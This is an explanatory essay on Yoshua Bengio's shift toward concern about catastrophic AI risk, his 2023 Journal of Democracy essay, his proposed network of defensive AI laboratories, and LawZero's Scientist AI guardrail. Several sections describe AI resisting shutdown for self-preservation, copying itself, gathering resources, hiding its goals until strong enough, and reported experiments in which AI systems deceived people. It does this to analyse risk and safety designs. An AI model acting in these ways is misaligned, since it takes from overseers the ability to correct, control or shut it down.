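# Yoshua Bengio's "AI and Catastrophic Risk" and His Change of Mind about AI

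## What did Bengio believe before 2023, and what changed his mind?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's institute for artificial intelligence. He has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In October 2023 the *Journal of Democracy* published his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. In it he argued that machines more capable than people might appear within a few years, that they could threaten democracy and even human survival, and that a group of democracies should fund nonprofit laboratories to build defences. Eight years earlier, though, he had complained in print about people who spread fear of AI.

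### Some terms

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers on data. In an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Bengio described it as a brain-inspired way of getting knowledge into computers by letting them learn from examples. In a network that recognises images, the first layer takes in pixels, later layers respond to edges and corners, and the last ones respond to whole objects. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they don't program what each layer responds to. The network learns this from data through backpropagation, which measures the error in the network's output and passes it back through the layers, so that each unit changes a little in the direction that would have reduced the error.

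Superhuman AI here means AI that exceeds human ability across many important intellectual tasks, so a program that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify. An AI agent takes actions itself to pursue a goal, while a chatbot only answers questions.

Misalignment is a gap between what people intend an AI system to do and what it pursues. Bengio compares it to a contract between two companies. The contract cannot cover every circumstance, so a clever contractor can follow its letter while defeating its purpose. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee that July, he added that the contractor may understand the spirit of the contract and still follow only the letter. Greater intelligence therefore does not by itself make a machine behave better.

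### What he said from 2015 to 2019

By early 2015, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could endanger humanity. Bengio replied in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that people in his field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it confused the public and might put off investors and students. He also feared that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers.

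He gave his reasons at more length the next January, when Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether an AI might start improving itself and slip out of control. Bengio answered that machines do improve themselves, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", through millions of examples that people had often labelled by hand. That was a fair description of the methods of 2016, but it left open what later methods might do. Bengio agreed that people ought to be discussing the eventual consequences. For the foreseeable future, he worried about misuse: military applications, manipulative advertising, and the loss of many jobs. A commenter in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum thread about the interview, claimed to be a PhD student in his lab and wrote that Bengio had already "moved on this issue". The comment is weak evidence because it is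 anonymous, though it fits what Bengio did next.

In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI and signed the resulting Asilomar Principles. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference and had not really known the people who worked on it. One principle required that designers be able to *assure* the alignment of highly autonomous systems with human values. Bengio said "assure" was too strong, because much of what people value is innate and neither machine learning nor introspection may be able to recover it. So he doubted perfect alignment six years before he sounded any alarm about alignment. The dangers he ranked highest in that interview were people handling AI irresponsibly or using it maliciously for personal gain, and he thought that inequality of wealth and power made both more likely.

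Bengio told Ford that it was "useless to guess a date" for human-level AI "because we have no clue", except that it would not come in the next few years. In June 2019 he said much the same to the media scholar Toshie Takahashi, in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*: "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years." He was blunter about misuse, calling the dangers of abuse "very real" in an interview with *Nature* that Common Dreams reported in *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019).

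### The coffee robot

The fullest record of Bengio's thinking before 2023 is a 2019 Facebook argument, which a forum user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun had posted an article, written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with a toy problem.

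Suppose a robot's only aim is to fetch coffee, and it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A person nearby will switch it off first with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected score is 1, so pressing is the better choice for any *p* above zero. Russell's point was that this calculation involves no hatred, ambition or survival instinct. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching almost any other goal.

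LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, just as no carmaker would leave out the brakes. Subtracting a penalty *c* for disabling a person does work in this calculation, since the robot leaves the button alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. Zador objected that a robot which attacked people would risk retaliation, which also acts as a penalty for pressing the button. But adding penalties works only if the designer knows which ones to include. Russell pointed out that Facebook had built a system around clicks, found that this was the wrong objective and had to change it, even though the machine was not very intelligent. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there were too many caveats to add each one by hand.

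Bengio acted as something like a moderator. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle misalignment. He wrote that "it's not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would manage in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not, given the harm the remaining 0.1% might do. Bengio told one participant that such machines would not arrive soon, and he sided with LeCun against the "terminator scenarios" in the media. Yet he also found it hard "to completely deny" that future systems might outwit attempts to set their objectives, and he noted that as agents grow more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more harm and leave less time to react.

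He raised a further worry that nobody else had pressed. Even if alignment were solvable, how could anyone guarantee that no single person, out of greed or stupidity, would release a dangerous system? That would not take superhuman AI, he added, and it would get worse as AI put more power into the hands of one person or organisation. (LeCun, for his part, proposed machines to police other machines, an idea that Bengio would later take up himself.)

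### The winter and spring of 2023

Bengio describes his change of mind in a post on his website dated 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that for most of his career he gave no thought to the harmful uses of his research, because the results were so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. When deep learning moved into industry in the 2010s, he turned his attention to its social effects, worked on medical and climate applications, and contributed to the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

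In 2019 he read an advance copy of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which made him more aware of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. He followed the argument but carried on as before. According to the post, he believed at the time that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He thought the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening, and that society would benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. He also thought the eventual machines would probably be so different from current ones that nobody could usefully design safety measures for them yet. These beliefs depended on human-level AI being far off, so expecting it sooner was enough to weaken them all.

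When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He had spent years trying to give neural networks what psychologists call System 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, and ChatGPT's incoherent answers suggested to him that these were still missing. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was then visibly better at reasoning. This unsettled him because the underlying design had probably not changed, and the gains had come from more computing power and from longer training or more and better data.

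He had also been working for over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. This work, together with what he saw in ChatGPT and GPT-4, led him to shorten his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Counted from the date of the post, that is roughly 2028 to 2043. Outsiders could test the chatbots themselves, but it was much harder for them to judge his hunch about his own unfinished research.

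Bengio also expected AI to surpass the human level. Drawing on a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, he pointed out that human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers exchange information many orders of magnitude faster. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from the same month, he explained that a system can therefore copy itself onto many computers, let each copy learn something different and pool the results. He told the Senate that ChatGPT had taken in, within a few months, as much text as a person reading every day could get through in tens of thousands of lifetimes. He concluded that a computer with human-level learning ability would become superhuman almost at once. But human-level learning ability is a large condition, and Bengio granted that evolution had given brains some useful built-in tricks that AI systems still lacked.

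The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio is the first signatory listed. In a post explaining why he signed, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he said that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. The reasons he stressed were mostly about people: political disinformation, competition between companies, and the concentration of power. He mentioned harmful autonomous systems as a longer-term risk, but insisted that the letter was not a prediction that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future.

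On 30 May he signed a second statement, this time with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with both the statement and the earlier letter.

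Bengio's emphasis changed between the two signatures. In the August post, he writes that his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. He had realised that a few instructions or a little extra training could make a harmless chatbot serve malicious ends, and that AutoGPT, a free program released that spring, could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet. He began to read the literature on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build an AI agent that people could reliably control. He feared loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

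Bengio explained his reasoning most plainly that autumn to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He had learned from Russell that making AI safe was hard, and from ChatGPT that there might be little time to do it. "One plus one equals two," he said. His alarm depended on both beliefs. According to Bengio's Senate testimony, LeCun also expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun was not alarmed, because he thought control would be fairly easy. The two men disagreed far more about the difficulty of control than about when human-level AI would arrive.

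### Why it took so long

Much of the August post is about psychology. Bengio writes that researchers want to see their work as good for the world and find it painful to consider that it may be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for a reassuring argument. He told Lovely that he had not paid much attention a decade earlier, when he supervised David Krueger, a master's student who was very concerned about these risks. Like many people, he said, he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

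This account is believable as a description of one man, but it is limited as an explanation of why other experts disagree, because a scientist who has publicly announced a change of mind also has something to defend. Bengio assumes that biases still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

He wrote the post partly to correct the BBC, which had run the headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never made that statement to the BBC or to anyone else, and that he had only called the situation emotionally challenging for people who had built careers on doing something useful. But Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, quotes him from the same BBC interview as saying "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". If the quotation is right, he did use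 the word, and his fair complaint is that the headline tied it to his life's work.

### Checking the account

In the August post, Bengio recalls his earlier opinions after changing his mind. The older interviews support most of his account, but it needs two corrections.

Bengio changed his mind about when human-level AI might arrive. He has described his former estimate as decades to centuries, as a few decades to a century and, agreeing with Lovely's figures, as 20 to 100 years. But in 2018 he declined to give an estimate, and in 2019 he allowed that it might take only ten years, so his earlier position was closer to uncertainty than to a prediction of a long wait. In 2023 he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, which leaves little room for the longer timelines he had previously considered possible.

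Bengio is too hard on himself about misuse. He writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe, but he raised misuse in 2016, again in 2017 and twice in 2019, and he brought it up unprompted in the Facebook debate. Concentration of power worried him in 2017 and still did in his October 2023 essay, so neither concern began with ChatGPT. He also admits that it never crossed his mind that some code should not be in everyone's hands. That admission is better supported, because in those years he talked about weapons, advertising and greed, but not about withholding research.

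Bengio's memory of his earlier views on loss of control closely matches the texts from the time. In 2019 he could state Russell's argument accurately and see the weak points in LeCun's reply, but he still treated loss of control as an interesting research problem that there was plenty of time to solve. Four years later he gave it far more weight, although the argument had hardly changed.

His view of his own research changed too. In 2017 he did not doubt the technical work itself, but he told Conn that he would be more comfortable with it if he also spoke to politicians and the media about its effects. By August 2023 he counted himself among those who had been racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control, and he told TIME that year that he intended to start shifting his work toward technical AI safety research.

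## What dangers does the essay describe, and why does it tie them to democracy?

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* is on pages 111 to 121 of the *Journal of Democracy*'s October 2023 issue (volume 34, number 4). The version on the journal's website is dated September 2023. The issue's other essays on AI, which the editors presented in the journal's *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023), deal with work, inequality and the redesign of democratic institutions.

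Bengio drew much of the essay from his earlier writing. He reused the account of misalignment, the three scenarios and the three recommendations (regulation, research on safety, and research on countermeasures) from his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The testimony built on two posts on his website. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, dated 22 May, sets out definitions, hypotheses and claims, with objections and his replies. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) answered more than twenty questions from an imagined sceptic, partly, he wrote, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". For the essay he expanded the argument about democracy, gave most of the space to countermeasures, and compressed the rest, so the essay states several steps without the arguments he gives for them in the posts.

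### Three kinds of harm

In the essay Bengio again compares misalignment to an incomplete contract, here between Party A, which gives the instructions, and Party B, which carries them out. His May post illustrates the problem with companies. Society wants them to provide good products without doing harm, but that is hard to put into rules, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. A company may then find it cheaper to pollute and pay the fine than to stop polluting. It may also lobby to change the law, in effect rewriting its own contract. Bengio adds that a more powerful company is likely to find more loopholes, and he expects the same of more capable AI.

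The comparison with contracts applies only to badly specified goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training and testing but unintended behaviour once it is in use. Specifying the goal perfectly would not prevent this, because the network can still learn a different one.

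Bengio sorts harms by whether people intend them and by who is misaligned with whom. The first category is deliberate misuse, as when a terrorist uses AI to develop a bioweapon. The AI does what its operator wants, and the misalignment is between the operator and society, so making the AI more obedient would increase the danger.

The second danger is unintended harm by a tool. The testimony gives the example of a lending system that treats people of colour unfairly because it learned from biased data. Bengio describes this kind of harm as misalignment between the operator and the AI, which is right if the lender wanted to be fair. That description is less convincing for another of his examples, systems that inadvertently cause political polarisation. If a social media company asks its AI for clicks and gets them, the AI has followed instructions, and the conflict is between the company and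 the public.

The third danger is loss of control. An AI with a goal of preserving itself resists attempts to switch it off, which puts it in conflict with its operator and with society. Someone may give it that goal on purpose, or the goal may arise as a means to another goal.

Bengio concentrates on misuse and loss of control. He uses "rogue AI" for both, meaning a powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. In May he used a looser definition, under which a "potentially rogue AI" was any autonomous system that *could* behave in catastrophically harmful ways. Every superintelligent agent without a guarantee of good goals is potentially rogue under that definition, and Bengio acknowledges that this is basically a consequence of his definitions. This argument shows that such a system could do great harm, without showing how likely that is.

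### From a slight misalignment to a rogue AI

The essay describes in a single paragraph how people could lose control of an AI. Even a slight misalignment can produce unintended goals, such as self-preservation and seeking power. An AI that aims to preserve itself will resist shutdown, and people may lose control of it if they fail to deactivate it. It might then copy itself across computers, gather resources such as electrical power, and even try to control or eliminate people.

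Bengio's reason for expecting self-preservation is that staying switched on helps with almost any other goal, which is also the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. This shows that a capable planner would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that training will produce such a planner, or how much weight the planner would give to survival.

The essay needs a separate argument for the word "slight" but doesn't give one. In the FAQ, Bengio writes that the difference in power between an AI and people would probably amplify a small error, much as a rich company gets more out of a loophole than a poor one. He also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure of what people want often stops being good when somebody optimises for it. These are fair reasons to expect some amplification, but neither indicates how much.

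An AI with a strong goal of self-preservation would almost by definition resist being shut down, but people might be able to overcome its resistance. The FAQ lists several obstacles, taken from the researcher Oliver Sourbut. The AI might gain power too quickly, or too quietly for anyone to notice, and it might have copies elsewhere. Even if the AI deceived no one, people might oppose switching it off because they depend on its services.

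The essay asserts without argument that the AI could copy itself and gather resources. In his earlier testimony, Bengio asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to break into other computers, earn money through fraud or trading, or pay people to do things for it. He concluded that strong guarantees of impossibility are hard to give. That is a sensible standard for certifying a system as safe, but a weak basis for a forecast, since many things that nobody can rule out never happen. The FAQ explains why the lack of a body would not be much of an obstacle: computers already run energy, logistics and finance, and an AI that talks to millions of people has to persuade or hire only a few of them.

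In the essay, Bengio calls the final step, conflict with people, only "conceivable". He and his co-authors gave an argument for it in 2025. An AI that wanted to ensure it was never switched off would have reason to end its dependence on people and then make them unable to interfere. While it was weaker than people, it would do better to cooperate and hide its goals. Bengio and his colleagues argue that this cooperation would last only as long as neither side could be sure of winning. But they add that an AI that learned it was going to be replaced might act early, even with poor odds. By then, experimenters had observed AI systems deceiving people in several settings where deception served a goal. That evidence supports the claim about hiding goals much more than the one about eliminating people.

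All of this assumes that no comparable AI opposes a rogue AI. In the FAQ, the imagined sceptic suggests that a large number of safe AIs could deal with it, and Bengio agrees that they would help. He worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and uses existing computing power to train a system far ahead of all others. He grants that society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough.

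The FAQ also contains a poll that turns the argument into a sum. Readers estimate four probabilities. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is that, given *A*, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic, and *C* that someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly

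*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

To take invented numbers, let *P*(A) be 50%, *P*(B) 20%, *P*(C) 50% and *P*(D) 90%. The risk comes to 3%. If *P*(D) is only 50%, it rises to 15%. So the result depends heavily on how well untested defences would work against an enemy that does not exist yet. (The formula also treats *B* and *C* as independent, though a careless world would probably see more of both.)

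Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. This is true only if dangerous users are very rare. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is practically certain, and cutting access to a thousand people still leaves a chance of about 63%.

### How democracy comes into it

Bengio makes two claims about democracy. One is that AI endangers it, and the other is that democracy makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

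Bengio points out that governments can use AI to watch people through cameras, monitor what they write online, and strengthen the police and the army. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which the FAQ recommends, adds that dictatorships have often fallen at weak moments, such as the death of the dictator, and that an AI would provide more continuity. Bengio also worries about companies and individuals. A few people in control of superhuman AI would have "a level of power never before seen in human history". Some of the damage could come sooner, since chatbots can already form intimate relationships with people and influence their opinions. In the FAQ, he wants governments to ban counterfeit human identities as severely as they ban counterfeit money.

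The second claim started as a reply to the objection that if one person with a computer could someday destroy humanity, perhaps the state should watch everyone. In the May post, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bengio mentioned that some people had considered a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen. He doubted that this would even prevent rogue AIs, because a government that powerful would devote itself to staying in power. He added in the FAQ that a ruling clique could easily convince itself that it would be safe from any mishap.

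By the time he wrote the essay, Bengio had made this a general argument that authoritarian regimes are more likely to handle powerful AI unsafely. He writes that they make unreliable decisions because nobody checks the ruler's beliefs, and that they care more about their own power than about the population.

The point about motives is the stronger of the two. It applies Bengio's account of misalignment to government, with citizens as Party A, the government as Party B, and elections as the citizens' way to revise the contract. But elections mostly correct mistakes after they happen, which is of little use against a catastrophe that prevents the next election. A democracy's advantage therefore has to come from whatever can stop a bad decision beforehand.

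### Dictators, voters and Bayes

To explain why dictators decide badly, Bengio compares them to a method of machine learning. Maximum likelihood training looks for the model under which the observed data would have been most probable. As Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, explains, several hypotheses may fit the data equally well, and this kind of training tends to settle on one of them and ignore the others. The system can then be confidently wrong. A Bayesian learner keeps all the plausible hypotheses and gives each a weight,

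*P*(H | D) ∝ *P*(H) × *P*(D | H).

Here *P*(H) is the plausibility of hypothesis H before the data, and *P*(D | H) is the probability of the data D if H is true. The learner makes a prediction by averaging over the hypotheses according to their weights. Bengio thinks democracies make decisions in a similar way, by considering and combining many points of view.

Suppose, using numbers that are not Bengio's, that the evidence justifies a government in assigning a 60% probability to a new AI system being safe and 40% to its being catastrophic. A dictator who considers only the more likely outcome would deploy the system. A Bayesian would weigh both outcomes by their probabilities. If deployment is worth 10 when the system is safe and −1,000 when it is catastrophic, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −394, while waiting is worth 0. With these values, deployment makes sense only if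 the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%.

If the question goes to 100 voters, and 60 are sure that the system is safe while 40 are sure that it is catastrophic, the majority deploys it, just as the dictator did. The larger group wins, however bad the outcome would be if the smaller group were right. Votes also aren't weighted by evidence, so a person who has studied the matter for years gets one ballot, the same as a person who has not thought about it.

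A better-known mathematical case for democracy comes from results described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, which show that, in suitable circumstances, many people together decide better than one. In the classical version, each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if that probability is 60%, but wrong about 98% of the time if it is 40%. Voters who all follow the same news are also hardly independent. A separate survey, also called *Jury theorems*, concludes that the idea that large crowds are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications. Even where the theorem holds, majorities do better because individual errors cancel out, which is a different mechanism from weighing hypotheses by evidence.

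In a later paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) identify a problem with averaging predictions. They imagine a committee of "wise" people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which can fail when the correct member is in the minority. Suppose that 19 members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and one puts it at 90%. The average is about 4.6%, so a rule that allows anything under 5% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose listening to the most pessimistic member, with a correction for how plausible that member's theory is.

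In political terms this looks more like a veto than a vote. The comparison still partly holds, because Bengio's description of democracy in the essay includes checks and balances, and a court or regulator that can block a dangerous project applies roughly the same rule as the mathematics. But it is hard to decide whose fears should count. In the model, the data and the prior determine which theories are plausible enough to matter, while in politics people fight over that question. A veto can also block a system that is safe and useful.

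Rivalry between countries is also a problem, because a democracy may cut corners on safety if it fears that a rival will build powerful AI first. Bengio does not compare how democracies and autocracies have handled dangerous technologies, and some of his own examples fit his argument poorly. In the FAQ he cites Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead in 1945 despite uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. A democracy ran the test, although the project was secret and voters had no say. The 2025 paper similarly cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

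Something like this may be happening with AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China is moving US policy towards the risk standards of autocracies, which put the interests of the state before the safety of individuals. Bengio did not expect democracies to resist such pressure by themselves. He warns in the essay that governments may want to use advances in AI for military, economic or political dominance, so he wanted his proposed laboratories to be independent even of the democracies that would fund them.

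## What did Bengio propose, would it work, and what came of it?

In the essay, Bengio asks governments to regulate AI and to fund research on making it safe and on countermeasures against rogue AIs. In his Senate testimony that July, he had called for national and international rules that apply the most scrutiny to the most severe risks. He wanted safety research to be open science and some of the work on countermeasures to be classified, and he compared the investment required with that of the space programme. In August, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US advisory committee on AI that regulation should begin with talks between the United States and China. The two countries would agree on safety standards and promise not to use powerful AI to launch military attacks or destabilise each other.

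Bengio wanted countermeasures because he expected regulation to have gaps. Some countries would have weak rules or none. Companies and armies might skimp on safety to beat a competitor, criminals would ignore the rules, and regulators did not yet know how best to evaluate the dangers. He writes that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, so "humanity needs a Plan B". Taken literally, that standard would also rule out his Plan B, which carries some risk of catastrophe itself, so it is more useful to compare the danger the plan adds with the danger it removes.

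### A network of laboratories

Plan B is defensive AI, a safe and highly capable system that protects people against rogue AIs. Bengio imagines AI trolls that study people online and persuade them to adopt opinions or take actions, and millions of computer viruses coordinating an attack that no human team could devise. Engineers designed existing cyber defences to stop human attackers, so he thinks it logical to seek help against smarter-than-human AIs from machines that also surpass human intelligence.

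Laboratories in several democracies would build these machines. Each would be an independent nonprofit, funded mostly by governments, whose only mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. In the August statement, Bengio wrote that they would work much like academic laboratories, except that they would share classified findings only with one another and could afford the necessary talent and computers. He suggested the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as possible members.

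Bengio wants the defences kept secret because a rogue AI could read any description of them on the internet. He also wants the laboratories to keep secret any discovery that makes AI more capable, because he expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, and the defenders have to be smarter than those AIs. The laboratories would share safe and useful discoveries, for medicine or the climate, with universities and industry.

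The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards, and perhaps pool their computers and part of their money. It would also work with a body representing all countries, including undemocratic ones, so that safety methods could spread. Bengio hoped that a link to an institution like the United Nations would keep a few rich countries from holding all the power at the expense of the Global South.

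Bengio distrusts companies and governments for different reasons. A company's investors expect growing revenue, so it would keep important discoveries from its rivals. If one laboratory got far ahead this way, its failure alone would endanger everyone. A company would also be reluctant to settle for AI that cannot act by itself, which is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A government might use the technology against other countries or against its opponents at home. He therefore wants democracies to negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such uses.

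### Secrecy and the race

Bengio's argument for democracy relies on many people being able to check a decision, but very few could check a classified laboratory. In December 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* suggested a board with members from civil society, universities and other countries. Such a board could ask who controls the laboratory and for what purpose. It would have much more trouble judging whether a system is safe, since it would depend on the laboratory for its information, and most of the outside scientists who might notice a mistake would never see the work. Losing their scrutiny would be serious because, by Bengio's account, nobody yet knows how to guarantee safety.

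Secrecy also weakens the ban on seeking dominance. The laboratories would cooperate closely with their member states' security services, and a secret Five Eyes AI programme would look much like a weapons programme to Beijing. China could not verify the ban, so it would have reason to start its own programme. Bengio took the rivalry seriously enough to want to talk to China first, but his essay includes no way for outsiders to check what the laboratories were doing.

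Speed is another problem, because a defensive AI has to match the strongest system it may meet. The network must therefore work at the frontier of AI or fail at its task. Bengio saw the danger and wrote in the December statement that, without progress on control, nobody should start a race and "create the very danger we seek to avoid". He does not say what a laboratory should do if it learns to build a stronger system before it learns to build a safe one. Its defences fall behind if it waits, but it may produce the rogue AI itself if it goes ahead. Sharing within the network also makes theft easier, because a spy needs to get into only the least secure member.

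### Machines against machines

The idea of defensive AI had come up in the 2019 Facebook argument, where LeCun and Zador used it as a reason not to worry. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a machine built only to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, arguing that specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell called this kind of solution "frankly terrifying" and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took him to mean that people might end up worse off, since the defenders would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that he meant something like police, with authority over AI systems but not people.

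LeCun's rule about specialised machines works for chess because both sides have to play chess. A rogue AI could choose how to attack, and a program that only stops computer viruses would be no help against a biological one. A defender against a general opponent has to be fairly general too, so Russell's worry applies again. By 2023 Bengio had accepted both the idea and the worry. He writes in the essay that the assistants might also go rogue, either because an operator seizes control or because everyone loses control.

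Even a perfectly loyal defender might lose if attack is easier than defence. Bengio argues that a rogue AI from one laboratory would face several good AIs at least as capable, but that might not offset the attacker's advantage. In computer security, a defender with a head start can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Against an engineered virus, it would have to design a vaccine and then wait for people to manufacture it and deliver it to billions of others, and more intelligence would shorten only part of that process. Bengio mentions both kinds of attack but doesn't discuss how much harder defence is against one than the other.

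### One laboratory or five

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five laboratories has an independent 2% chance of producing a rogue AI. The chance that at least one of them does is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. With a single laboratory the chance is 2%, but there would be no comparable AI to oppose a rogue one. If an unopposed rogue AI always causes disaster, five laboratories are safer than one only if the other four can stop a rogue AI more than about 79% of the time.

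Whether the network is worth having depends on how likely outsiders are to produce a rogue AI. Suppose the chance is 20%, and the network would stop any rogue AI, including its own, half the time. The network then cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to about 14%. But if outsiders have only a 5% chance, the network raises the risk from 5% to about 7%.

The five risks would probably not be independent. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches but also to share their progress, and the more they share, the more likely they are to make the same mistake. If one flaw turned all five systems rogue, the chance of failure would be back at 2%, but no system would be left to defend against them.

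### How Scientist AI would work

The essay describes what a defensive AI should do, but not how to build a safe one. In February 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is designed to explain and predict without having goals of its own. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

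The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will work, the system might answer "70%" and give its reasons, but it would not try to get the drug approved. Bengio and his colleagues propose to keep the system free of goals by making its training objective independent of its effects on the world. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist. When forecasting an election, for example, it then could not take account of the forecast's influence on voters. The training problem has a single best solution, and Bengio and his colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which in some experiments became more deceptive with more computing power.

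Scientist AI could help scientists, help researchers build more powerful AI safely, and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the software blocks it if the estimate is above a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The paper also recommends checks that are partly independent of Scientist AI, which is sensible, since a guardrail that misjudges one patch may make the same mistake on the next.

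### The 2026 safety case

LawZero's main result of 2026 is a set of mathematical conditions under which training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set them out in July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

They would first use software to rewrite most of the training text as a record of who claimed what, so that "X" becomes "author A wrote X". The system, which they call the Predictor, then has to estimate whether X is true as part of explaining why A wrote it. If a story contains a robot pleading to stay switched on, the Predictor treats the plea as something to explain, and training does not reward it for making similar pleas. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each.

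During training, nobody rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and his colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It is the main difference between the Predictor and today's assistants, which, according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, learn to please users and so to "care" about the effects of what they write. To preserve this property, engineers also must not choose between two versions of the Predictor by how well they performed in the world, though they may add observations of that performance to the data for a later training run.

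The central theorem then has the form

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. As a made-up example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

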